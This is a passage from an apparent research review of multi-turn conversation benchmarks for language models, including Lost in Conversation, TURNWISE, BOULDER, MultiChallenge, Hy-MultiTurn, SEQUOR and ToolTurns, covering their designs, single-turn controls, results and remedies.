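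Without seeing the training data, it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a benchmark or only on the articles behind it. *LatestEval* (2023) measures perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. QuAC's perplexity was close to that of well-known Wikipedia text and much lower than that of new Wikipedia articles, which the paper treats as a sign of memorisation. But QuAC's passages come from Wikipedia, so a model trained on the articles but not on QuAC would probably also predict them well. HELM's developers list the known evidence of contamination for their tests and say its extent remains largely unclear.

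Either form of contamination can raise a score but is unlikely to lower it, so contamination mostly weakens high scores as evidence. A tester can check for it by changing a fact in the passage, such as the year a society was founded, and asking the same questions. A model that still gives the original year is answering from memory.

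## The same task given at once and over several turns (2025 to 2026)

Evaluations with gold or predicted history both test a model inside a conversation, so neither shows how well it would do the same task in a single turn. From 2025, several teams built tests that pair each conversation with a single-turn control containing the same facts. A consistent difference between the two versions therefore comes from how the task was delivered, whereas a history ablation can also remove facts that the model needs.

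In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 language models. The paper first appeared in 2025 and won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, according to Microsoft's code page for it, *Lost in Conversation*.

### Splitting an instruction into pieces

The team took instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks and split each one into pieces called shards. In one school maths problem, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the problem asks how long he needs to have 60. The first shard asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, and the other four mention the fight with his sister, his hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting. Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. A model given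 every shard except the one about melting would get 3 hours.

The first piece always states the goal, and the others can come in any order. A language model split and reworded the instructions. To check that no information had been lost, the team ran each split instruction ten times with all the pieces in one message and ten times with the pieces shuffled. They dropped an instruction if either score was below 80% of the score for the original wording, then reviewed the rest by hand.

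GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It has the whole instruction and reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing the piece that best fits the tested model's last reply. The tested model is not told that the instruction is incomplete. It can ask for details, discuss the problem or try to answer. The system scores every attempt and counts the best one, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or no pieces are left. This favours the multi-turn version, because a model that gets everything in one message has only one attempt.

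The main experiment compares the original instruction in one message, its pieces as a bullet list in one message, and the same pieces spread over several turns. The bullet list is the closer single-turn control because it contains the same reworded pieces as the conversation.

### One conversation from start to finish

In another maths problem, the user wants the total calories in Andrew's pastries. There are six pieces, and the tested model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

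In the first message, the user asks only for the total. The model invents four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and estimates the calories in each. The user then says in the second message that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls, and in the third that he also baked 300 mini blueberry muffins. The model adds these to its list as the fifth and sixth kinds and guesses the calories in both.

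Next, the user says that a mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one. The model applies this to the pastries it made up. The fifth message gives 600 calories for a normal cinnamon roll, and the model correctly calculates 200 × 200 = 40,000 for the rolls. The last message gives 450 calories for a normal muffin, and the model correctly calculates 300 × 150 = 45,000 for the muffins. It then gives 45,000 as its final answer instead of adding the two totals to get 85,000.

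The state the model needed was just two kinds of pastry, their numbers and their calories. All of this was in the user's messages, and no message changed an earlier one. The model did both multiplications correctly but lost track of the question and spent much of the conversation on pastries the user had never mentioned. A system that kept only the last two turns would do well on CoQA but could not solve this problem, because the numbers of rolls and muffins come from the second and third messages.

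### How far the scores fell

The six tasks have between 90 and 120 instructions each, and the team ran every instruction ten times per model and condition. The table averages the models' scores for each task, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
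| Calls to software tools | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| School maths | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Captions for tables | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

Across tasks and models, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split over several turns than when it was given in its original form. This is a relative drop, such as from 90 to 55. When the pieces were put in one message as a bullet list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording and splitting the instruction explain only a small part of the loss. The effect was larger for Python functions and database queries, where the bullet list alone lowered scores by between 6 and 7 points.

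Command A scored slightly higher on captions over several turns (27.9) than with the original instruction (27.7), although Laban and colleagues say that every model got worse on every task. Stronger models lost about the same share of their scores as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its score and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8%.

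There was no drop on a seventh task, translating ten German sentences that the user supplied two at a time. GPT-4o scored 35.9 when given the whole text at once and 40.9 over several turns. A model can translate each pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones, whereas one new fact can change the whole answer to a maths problem. Splitting a task over several turns is therefore not enough to cause the drop.

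### Lower ability or less consistency

A model's average score can fall because it can no longer solve some problems or because it solves them less reliably. Suppose a model solves nine of ten problems in every run when it gets the original instructions at once, but averages 60% when they are spread over several turns. It might now solve six problems every time and always fail the other four. Or it might still be able to solve nine, but succeed on each in only six or seven runs out of ten.

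Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and calculated two measures from the scores. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, which shows how well the model does in a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction was split over several turns instead of given all at once, average aptitude fell from about 76 to 65, or roughly 15%, and unreliability rose from about 24 to 50 points, or 112%.

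So the models could still solve most of these problems over several turns, but not consistently. Making their output less random didn't fix this. At temperature 0, the least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points over several turns, compared with 2.8 with the original instruction. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### What goes wrong

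The team looked for causes in the transcripts and found four patterns.

- **Answering too early.** On maths and Python, conversations in which the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average. Those in which it waited until the last fifth scored 64.4.
- **Building on earlier attempts.** Answers grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct Python functions were 27% longer than those written from the original instruction.
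- **Neglecting the middle turns.** When the user supplied documents over eight turns, 20% of the citations in the final summary were to documents from the last turn, and 8% each to those from the second and third.
- **Writing too much.** On five of the six tasks, a model's longer replies went with lower scores.

These are correlations, so waiting may not cause success. A model may wait longer on the problems it understands better.

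Two further conditions are better evidence, because the team changed the conversation itself. In the first, called Recap, the user ends a failed conversation by saying that the earlier solutions were wrong and listing all the pieces again. In the second, Snowball, the user repeats all the earlier pieces at every turn. The scores are averages over four tasks:

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
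| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Pieces over several turns | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Snowball | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Recap recovered about half of the loss, and Snowball less than a third. In Recap, the last message contains everything in the bullet list, but the models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than with the list alone. Forgetting the user's facts can't explain that remaining gap, because the models had just reread them all. The difference is the conversation before that message, including the models' own wrong answers.

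Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested directly how much those answers matter. They took finished conversations from the same 627 instructions, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final reply again. If the model's earlier replies were the main problem, this should have removed most of the drop.

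Replacing the model's earlier replies raised the average score only from 55.0 to 57.7, while the average gap between giving the original instruction at once and spreading it over several turns was about 19 points. Tool calls improved by 22.3 points, but Python functions got worse by 13.3, presumably because a model's earlier code is often a useful draft. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, the change turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. Some of these reversals are chance, because a model can give a different answer when it runs again. In a smaller control with 40 conversations, though, replacing the replies helped much more than asking the model to answer again.

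The team also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing. Harmful replies were no more common near the end of a conversation, so a rule such as "ignore everything before the last two turns" would not identify them.

Much of the drop remains even without the model's own mistakes in the transcript. Rewording probably accounts for a little of it, and some of the user's messages make less sense without the replies that prompted them. The rest seems to occur because models are worse at combining facts that arrive in separate messages.

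### Earlier turns that the question doesn't need

In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the final request is complete and the earlier turns are only related to it. They took requests from AlpacaEval, a single-turn benchmark for chat models, and added earlier requests on similar topics, for up to eight user turns in total. GPT-4 wrote the replies to the earlier requests, so every tested model saw the same history.

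GPT-4.1 then judges the tested model's final reply in two ways. The first compares it with GPT-4's reply to the same request without a conversation. The second compares it with the tested model's own reply to the request without a conversation. In the second comparison, a win rate below 50% means that the model does worse after a conversation than at the start of one. The results in percent include the model's win rate against GPT-4 on the original AlpacaEval:

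| Model | Against GPT-4, no conversation | Against GPT-4, after a conversation | Against its own single-turn reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |

The team compared each model's multi-turn replies with its own single-turn replies to remove differences in general ability. The multi-turn replies lost for nine of the ten models. The comparison with GPT-4 hardly shows this drop for GPT-4.1, which beats GPT-4 so often that a slightly worse reply still wins.

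However, the comparison with GPT-4 corrects for the length of the replies, while the comparison with the model itself uses a plain win rate. If models write shorter replies later in a conversation and the judge prefers long ones, the second comparison would show a loss even if the content was as good.

Because each request stands alone, *TURNWISE* doesn't test whether a model remembers anything. A model could ignore the conversation and tie with itself at 50%. A score below that shows that the earlier turns made its answers worse. A test like CoQA can't detect this because its questions usually need the history.

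### Travel questions inside and outside a dialogue

The third design gives a model the same reasoning problem both on its own and as the last question in a conversation with a travel assistant. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) uses this design in a benchmark called BOULDER. Its eight tasks include working out the price of a group's train tickets, finding the last train that arrives before sunset, and choosing the shortest walk between several sights. A program generates the problems from a database, so the team can make new ones that no model has seen in training.

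Some problems require the model to collect information from several turns. In the walking task, the assistant books a hotel. The user asks about two to four sights, one at a time, and then asks for the order that minimises the walking distance from the hotel. The assistant's earlier messages come from templates, and the transcript includes the results of its database searches. The isolated version gives the model the same data and asks the question directly.

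The team tested eight models on 100 examples of each task. On a scale from 0 to 1, seven of them scored between about 0.87 and 0.97 on the isolated problems. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored just above 0.70 because it often tried to write a program instead of solving the problem. All eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the dialogue, and the smaller models' scores generally fell the most. Limiting the assistant to two sentences lowered the scores only slightly further.

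A dialogue differs from an isolated task in several ways, so the team changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add conversation turns to the isolated task | Scores fell |
| Merge the user's requests in the dialogue into one message | Scores rose |
| Remove the tools from the dialogue | Scores often rose, but stayed below the isolated task |
| Remove travel topics that the question doesn't need | Mixed |
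| Add the role of a polite travel assistant to the isolated task | Scores fell for about half the models |
| Tell the assistant to take more time over reasoning | Some models improved, but a large gap remained |

The first two rows suggest that the turns themselves are the largest cause. The earlier replies in these rows come from templates, so the tested model's later answers can't be building on its own earlier mistakes, as they can in the pastry problem.

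The replies suggest another explanation. The models usually worked through the isolated problems step by step, but in the dialogue they tended to give a short answer first and justify it afterwards. When asked for the price of a hotel booking, Command A replied £1,024 and then listed costs of £750, £365 and £73, which add up to £1,188. Qwen3 30B said that trains ran every 30 minutes when they ran every 60, and invented the departures in between. Some models refused to calculate, or asked for an address that was already in the conversation.

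Part of the gap therefore comes from the style of the replies. Short, friendly replies in the transcript may lead a model to write another one, and a model that doesn't write out its working makes more arithmetic mistakes. The team didn't test models that reason privately before replying because it considered them too slow and expensive for this kind of service. Such models could avoid this problem, although o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others when instructions were split over several turns.

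### What the pairs add to history ablations

The 2018 ablations could not show whether a CoQA or QuAC model used the history as well as it would have used the same facts in a single message. Human rewrites of the questions allowed a closer comparison, but they did not always contain the same facts as the conversation.

The controls in the newer studies separate several of these possibilities. The bullet list shows how much rewording lowers performance, and Recap shows that repeating the facts does not fully restore it. Replacing the model's replies measures the effect of its own words, and *TURNWISE* measures the effect of turns that carry no needed information. The results suggest several causes rather than one.

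The choice of single-turn control can also change whether conversation seems to help or hurt a model. *SCB* (2026) applies the three conditions to models that listen and speak. GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% with the original instruction, 81.6% with the pieces in one bulleted message and 76.6% over several turns. The bullet list is the better control because it has the same wording as the conversation. By that measure, all four commercial systems tested did worse over several turns, by between 5.0 and 25.3 points.

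### A user who doesn't object, and pieces that nobody would send

A real user who asked about Andrew's pastries and got an estimate for chocolate croissants would probably object at once, but the simulated user, GPT-4o-mini with a list of facts to reveal, goes on to the next fact. If objections help a model recover, the test exaggerates how much performance drops when a task is given over several turns.

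Laban and colleagues think the drop is more likely an underestimate. Their simulated user always states the goal first, supplies every fact by the end, and never misunderstands a reply or gives up in frustration. Both arguments are plausible, and only tests with real users could settle which effect is larger. Recap gives some evidence against the first argument, since its user says that the earlier answers were wrong and about half of the loss still remains. But that correction comes only at the end, when the model may already have made several attempts.

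People do leave things out of instructions, so splitting one into single facts is less artificial than it may seem. In a study cited by Laban and colleagues, annotators who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat included everything only 34% of the time. To test whether the size of the pieces matters, the team took 31 instructions with eight pieces and merged the pieces into fewer, larger ones. The drop appeared with just two pieces. They conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference, which fits the GPT-4o-mini results fairly well. But GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight, so finer splitting did make that model less consistent.

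The simulated user is also a limited test of dialogue state. The pieces fit together in any order, so none replaces an earlier one. A model could have the complete state at the end by copying each of the user's facts into a list, without ever deleting an entry.

### Newer models

The original experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team later repeated it with models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

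Li and colleagues published their replication in September 2026. The gap between scores with the original instruction and scores over several turns was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with the original instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest gap.

GPT-4o, which both studies tested, lost about 28 points on average over the six tasks in the original experiment and 19.3 in the replication. The model is nominally the same, so the difference probably comes from the set-up. For example, Li and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0 and scored only the final reply. Comparing GPT-5.6 Luna's 13.7 points with the original 28 would therefore exaggerate the progress. Within the replication, Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o, so the problem is smaller but still there.

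### Remedies

As a simple remedy, Laban and colleagues warned GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2. They advise users to ask a lost model to consolidate everything they have told it so far, then paste the result into a new conversation. This in effect replaces the transcript with a written dialogue state.

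In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the drop in performance when a task is spread over several turns comes from a breakdown in communication between the user and the model, not a lack of ability. Their system adds a mediator that uses past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions for the model. This reduced the drop for a range of models.

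Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, change the model instead. They first train it on conversations in which it asks for missing details or waits, and answers only when it has enough information. In the second stage, the original model reads all the pieces in one message while the model in training reads them over several turns. The training then pushes the second model's word-by-word probabilities for the final answer towards the first's. The model thus learns from its own single-turn ability, with no stronger teacher. On school maths, accuracy changed as follows:

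| Model | Pieces in one message, before training | Several turns, before training | Several turns, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

Training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap. Learning to wait explained only part of the improvement, since the first stage alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7 to 55.6. The models also improved greatly on database queries and tool calls after a little extra training on the answer formats. This is good evidence that these models could already solve the problems but failed because of the conversation.

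*TURNWISE* reports a similar benefit for Olmo 3 7B. Adding 20,000 artificial conversations to one stage of its training raised its win rate against its own single-turn replies from 35.0% to 44.2% and barely changed its scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following. Using such conversations at an earlier stage also helped but lowered the knowledge score by about four to five points.

The results of *Found in Conversation* may depend partly on how its test conversations were made. The same splitting procedure produced the training conversations, so the models could have learned that this kind of user always supplies the missing fact if they wait. The database and tool tasks can't rule this out because they use the same kind of user. Chen and colleagues also tried a user who breaks this pattern by stating false values and correcting them later. The trained Llama 3.1 8B was about as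 accurate as with the usual user, which suggests that it could replace an old value with a new one. They describe this test, which used only one model, as preliminary.

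## Multi-turn tests of general assistants and agents (2023 to 2026)

In the test where Laban and colleagues measured a 39% drop, the simulated user reveals one fact at a time and never changes any of them. Real users also mention things in passing, revise their instructions and refer back to much earlier turns. Several benchmarks test general assistants on such conversations, and one of the newest does the same for agents, which can call software tools as well as reply.

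MT-Bench, an early and popular test from 2023, has 80 conversations of two turns each, and a language model grades the replies. The second message can depend on the first through a reference, an omission or a correction, but it can't combine facts from several earlier turns because there is only one. A system that remembered only the most recent exchange would therefore have all the context it needed. MT-Bench also no longer separates strong models. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly perfect scores for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) puts the best models above 9 out of 10. Scores this close together may differ by less than the grading error.

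### Facts and instructions from early in the conversation

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues built MultiChallenge as a harder replacement. It has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a user message, and the tested model writes only the reply to that message. There are four categories:

| Category | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference memory | 113 | While looking for a restaurant, a user mentions that his girlfriend has nut allergies. Later he asks for dessert recipes for her. |
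| Instruction retention | 69 | A festival organiser rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films. |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The assistant has said to register an e-reader after connecting it to wifi. The user, now connected, says that all that's left is to choose a book. |
| Version editing | 41 | A user wants to go back to the plan from before a workshop's ending time changed. |

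Instruction retention depends on omission over many turns, since the user doesn't repeat the rule about age ratings. It doesn't test correction, because users in this category never contradict their first instruction. Inference memory requires the model to notice which earlier details matter, and sometimes to combine details from several turns. In the dessert example, the model needs only one earlier fact and has to work out who "her" refers to.

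In version editing, the user makes a series of corrections and may return to a plan that later edits replaced, so recording only the latest value in each slot is not enough. In self-coherence, unlike in an ordinary correction, the user's latest message is wrong, and the model should not update its record to match.

The team used one language model to plan a conversation meant to make an assistant fail and a second to play the user. The assistant was chosen at random from six leading models of 2024. The team discarded conversations in which the assistant never failed. People reviewed and edited the rest, and the team kept only those that at least three of the six models failed.

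This selection largely determines the first results. If at least three of the six models fail each conversation, the six can't average more than 50% on those replies. The best of the six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. This score doesn't show that it fails most conversations of this kind, because the team had removed the easier ones. The organisers acknowledge a bias against the original six on the leaderboard page (Scale Labs, *MultiChallenge*), so comparisons with other models aren't strictly fair.

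Replies were also hard to grade. When a language model judged them from the whole conversation, its verdicts matched those of experienced raters only 36% of the time. A judge that approved every reply would agree about as often, since the tested models failed more than half of the conversations. The judge probably overlooked the same details as the models. The benchmark therefore gives the judge a yes/no question, written by a person for each conversation, that can be answered from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the dessert recipes contains nuts. Agreement rose to 93%. The judge no longer had to follow the conversation, because the person who wrote the question had already done so.

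*MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a revision that uses a new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and changes 54 conversations whose wording or grading was ambiguous. The new judge agreed with people over five percentage points more often than the old one. Gemini 3 Pro led the revised test with 65.67, ahead of GPT-5.1 with 63.41 and GPT-5 with 63.19. Scale Labs has since listed Muse Spark at 75.52, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.37 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 69.23, all above 66, the score Gupta and Siegel thought might be a soft ceiling for current methods. These three models share first place because their margins of error overlap.

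Progress has been uneven. Gemini 3 Pro passed 81.96% of the inference memory conversations, but no model scored above 57.50% on version editing, where the average was about 38.5%. Scores can also depend on things other than the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.02 without extended reasoning and 37.15 with the maximum amount, and worse memory is unlikely to explain the drop.

Selecting hard conversations doesn't establish that a model needs the history to pass. A model that never saw the allergy could suggest nut-free desserts by luck. Sending it only the last message would test for this. Version editing does require the history, because the plan the model must restore appears nowhere else.

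### Choosing between two facts

In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) suspected that models could do well on FaithDial, a set of conversations that supplies a snippet of knowledge for each reply, by paraphrasing the snippet and ignoring the conversation. A model with the whole history had a BLEU score of 15.5, and one trained and tested with only the latest three turns had 15.1, although the conversations averaged seven turns. The team then rewrote 1,080 of the conversations so that the right reply depended on the history. As a control, they also made a second version of each conversation in which the last message stands alone.

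In *CHARPEVAL* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2025), two professional annotators added five wrong replies to every conversation. In one conversation, the user says that he likes to bake bread in his spare time, and later that he also likes cooking cake, stews and broths. He then asks, "What ingredients do I need to get started baking in my spare time?" The snippet gives the ingredients of both cake and bread. "Baking" here means "baking bread", which the stand-alone version of the question states, but a system that used only the latest turn would find the cake ingredients instead.

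The tested model doesn't pick a letter. A program calculates how probable the model finds each reply as the next line of the conversation, and the most probable one counts as its choice. The table gives the choices of Qwen2.5 72B, one of the best models, on all the history-dependent questions:

| Kind of reply | In the bread example | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flour, water, yeast and salt | 48% |
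| Wrong fact from the snippet | Sugar and flour, for cake | 33% |
| Common fact about the right thing | Bread is a staple food | 8% |
| Common fact about the wrong thing | People serve cake at celebrations | 6% |
| Stock phrase | "The best thing since sliced bread" | 4% |
| True but not in the snippet | Bread and water make a simple meal | 1% |

Random choice would get 17% right, and no model got much above 50%. Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that models are bad at combining information from separate places in the input. This fits the most common error, in which the model finds the snippet but chooses the wrong half of it.

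The control suggests that the conversation causes little of this difficulty. Most models scored only one to three points higher on the stand-alone questions, and a few scored slightly lower, even though the question now names bread and the snippet contains the answer. So the main difficulty seems to be matching the question to the right fact, with or without a history. The scoring method may also play a part, since the reply a model finds most probable among six is not necessarily the one it would write. The team tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and notes that GPT-4 and Claude did quite well when they wrote their own replies to the 2024 questions.

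### Revisions, distant references and withheld actions

Ye and colleagues, at Tencent and Peking University, sorted real failures of a Chinese chatbot into six types. They checked 1,875 other conversations from a pool likely to contain problems. Of the 1,354 with a serious failure, 47.5% fitted one of the six types, and most of the rest were errors such as invented facts. Their benchmark, Hy-MultiTurn, has 209 newly written tasks of 12 to 76 turns, all in Chinese, with plenty of unrelated chat in between.

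| Dimension | Example | Dependence | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | A user complains about cat hair and 43 turns later asks for ten flowers, naming lilies, which are toxic to cats | Omission | 71.2 |
| Precise execution | A recipe must satisfy dozens of rules, some of which the user revises | Combination, correction | 87.4 |
| Constraint synthesis | A price goes from 99 to 79, 129 and back to 99 | Combination, correction | 90.0 |
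| Object localization | The user asks about the plants that fit several conditions at once | Combination | 95.2 |
| Action suppression | A manager wants a quarantine list before any condition for quarantine is met | Combination | 64.8 |
| Reference resolution | "Does it still go that way?", about a rule from a dozen turns earlier | Reference | 78.0 |

The scores are weighted percentages of the requirements that a reply meets. In three of the dimensions, a reply that gets the main point wrong scores zero. GPT-5.5 led overall with 77.2, and 41.1% of its replies met every requirement. That percentage is low partly because tasks have between 3 and 176 requirements. A model that met each of 60 requirements with 99% probability, independently, would meet all of them only 55% of the time.

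The price example comes closest to a full test of dialogue state. The annual price is the monthly price times twelve times a discount factor, and both the monthly price and the discount change several times. If their last values are 99 and 0.85, the answer is 99 × 12 × 0.85 = 1,009.80, and one outdated value makes it wrong. The discount is the better test because the monthly price ends where it began, so a model that ignored every revision would still get the monthly price right.

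Other tasks test other abilities along with state tracking. Grok 4.5 kept track of the cat and identified lilies as toxic, but recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. In one quarantine task, the final message lists each batch of medicine, the worrying sign and the missing formal step. The model needs to recall only the rule from the first message, which the user later repeats, and refuse an impatient manager. A model that replies poorly is more likely to have been too compliant than to have forgotten a fact.

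The designers wrote every final message so that it couldn't be answered without the earlier turns, but they don't report scores for the final messages alone. They also chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so the scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary conversations.

Ye and colleagues did test where the assistant's earlier replies should come from. In three dimensions, 17 models answered after their own replies, after replies that GPT-5.5 had written, or after the user's messages alone:

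| Dimension | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Constraint synthesis | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Action suppression | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

(The paper gives an average of 68.0 for GPT-5.5's replies, but the three scores average 61.5.) When prices and dates change, a model's own summaries preserve outdated values, and removing the summaries adds almost 14 points. Li and colleagues gained less than three points by blanking out replies in tasks where no fact changed. In the cat task, a good earlier reply helps because it can turn a passing remark into an explicit rule about safe plants.

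Three language models graded every dimension except precise execution, which a program checked. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84. But Qwen 3.6 gave scores three to four points higher overall than the other two, and on action suppression the judges' averages differed by up to 9.6 points. The ranking of the tested models hardly depended on the judge. Agreement between the judges doesn't rule out mistakes that all three make.

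### Instructions that add up or expire

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep following instructions such as "Don't use any pronouns" over 50 turns. The instructions come from real conversations, and a language model imitating 200 invented people writes the user's questions. The 1,400 conversations are divided among five set-ups. The first has one instruction that applies throughout, and the second has three. The third replaces the old instruction with a new one every five or ten turns. The fourth adds new instructions to the old ones until there are three, and the fifth mixes replacements and additions at random.

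Some tests replace an earlier instruction to check whether the system follows the correction, and others add instructions that it must combine with the earlier ones. A system that followed only the latest instruction would do perfectly on the replacements and fail on the additions, so using both kinds of test rules out that shortcut.

Accuracy at a given turn is the share of replies that follow every instruction in force. Average accuracy fell from the first turn to the last by 26% with one fixed instruction, 38% with three fixed instructions, 63% with added instructions and 27% in the mixed set-up. Whenever a new instruction replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its starting level and then fell faster than before. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by up to 12% in the easier set-ups but by 40% with added instructions.

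The 63% figure overstates how much a long conversation hurts performance, because the conversations it covers start with one instruction and end with three, and three are harder to follow at any length. A fairer comparison is with conversations that have all three instructions from the start. Once the third instruction had arrived, at turn 11 or 21, models did worse than at the same turn in those conversations, so receiving the instructions gradually made them harder to follow.

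SEQUOR partly controls for whether a model needs the history. It keeps an instruction only if every judge found that at least 70% of replies broke it when it was not given. A model that forgot the instruction should follow it by chance less than about a third of the time, whereas Gemini and the largest Qwen3 model followed instructions more than 70% of the time throughout the mixed set-up. But a model that has been avoiding pronouns can continue by imitating its last reply, without using the instruction. This imitation would also explain part of the decline, since after one slip the model has a bad example to copy.

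When a conversation grew too long for a model, the program dropped the oldest turns, which could include the instruction. This explains some of the decline, but not the 27% fall in the mixed set-up, where every instruction in force was at most 15 turns old.

The judge, GPT-oss-120B, correctly identified 98.8% of the replies that broke an instruction but only 88.3% of those that followed one. With three instructions, it would approve a reply that followed all three only about 69% of the time (0.883³) if its errors were independent. This lowers every score with three instructions and accounts for part of the fall as instructions accumulate. Some of the apparent errors may come from the test replies instead, since language models wrote them and the team checked only a subset.

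### An agent that has to ask

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) gives agents a looser version of the task in ShARC, where systems have to notice which condition is still open and ask about it. Each of its 2,620 problems opens with a request that omits a few details. In one, the simulated user asks when an upcoming "big game" will take place but leaves out the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October. The agent can ask questions, call software functions (about 26 per problem) or give an answer. The simulated user makes a follow-up request after each of the first two answers, and a language model judges the agent's performance on each of the three requests separately.

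Filling in the sport, the team and the month is like filling slots in the early dialogue state tracking contests. Unlike in ShARC, the conversation continues from the agent's own answers, so a bad answer can hurt how the agent handles the next request.

The best of nine agents, Claude Opus 4.8, has both of the top figures. It resolved 69.6% of requests and all three requests in 39.8% of dialogues. If the requests succeeded or failed independently, it would complete 0.696³, or 33.7%. The table compares this estimate with the results of four agents:

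| Agent | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All requests | Whole dialogues | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 69.6% | 39.8% | 33.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 67.9% | 37.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 26.0% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% | 55.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |

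Whole dialogues succeed more often than the estimate because successes and failures cluster. In one problem about a Samsung phone, the software returns a list of brands that stops at Lenovo, so GPT-5.4-mini failed all three requests. Errors also carry over to later turns. For example, GPT-OSS invented a schedule of Lakers games, and the user's follow-ups were about a game on one of the invented dates.

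The clustering is modest, however. If Opus's successes had overlapped as much as possible, it would have completed 65.4% of dialogues, its success rate on the request it handled worst. It completed 39.8%, which is much closer to the rate expected if its successes were independent. Most of the gap between 69.6% and 39.8% therefore comes from having to succeed three times in a row, and is only weak evidence about whether the agent lost track of the conversation.

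All nine agents did better on the first request than on either follow-up, but ToolTurns has no version without the history, so the difference could come from the requests themselves. Not every follow-up needs the history. To list the assets in the user's Ethereum wallet, the agent needs the address from the history, but a request for the start time of the October 25th game against the Golden State Warriors is nearly clear without it. Agents don't always need to ask the user questions either. Opus sent the user an average of 0.86 messages per dialogue besides its final answers, so it asked nothing in at least 14% of dialogues.

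### Errors of the simulated user

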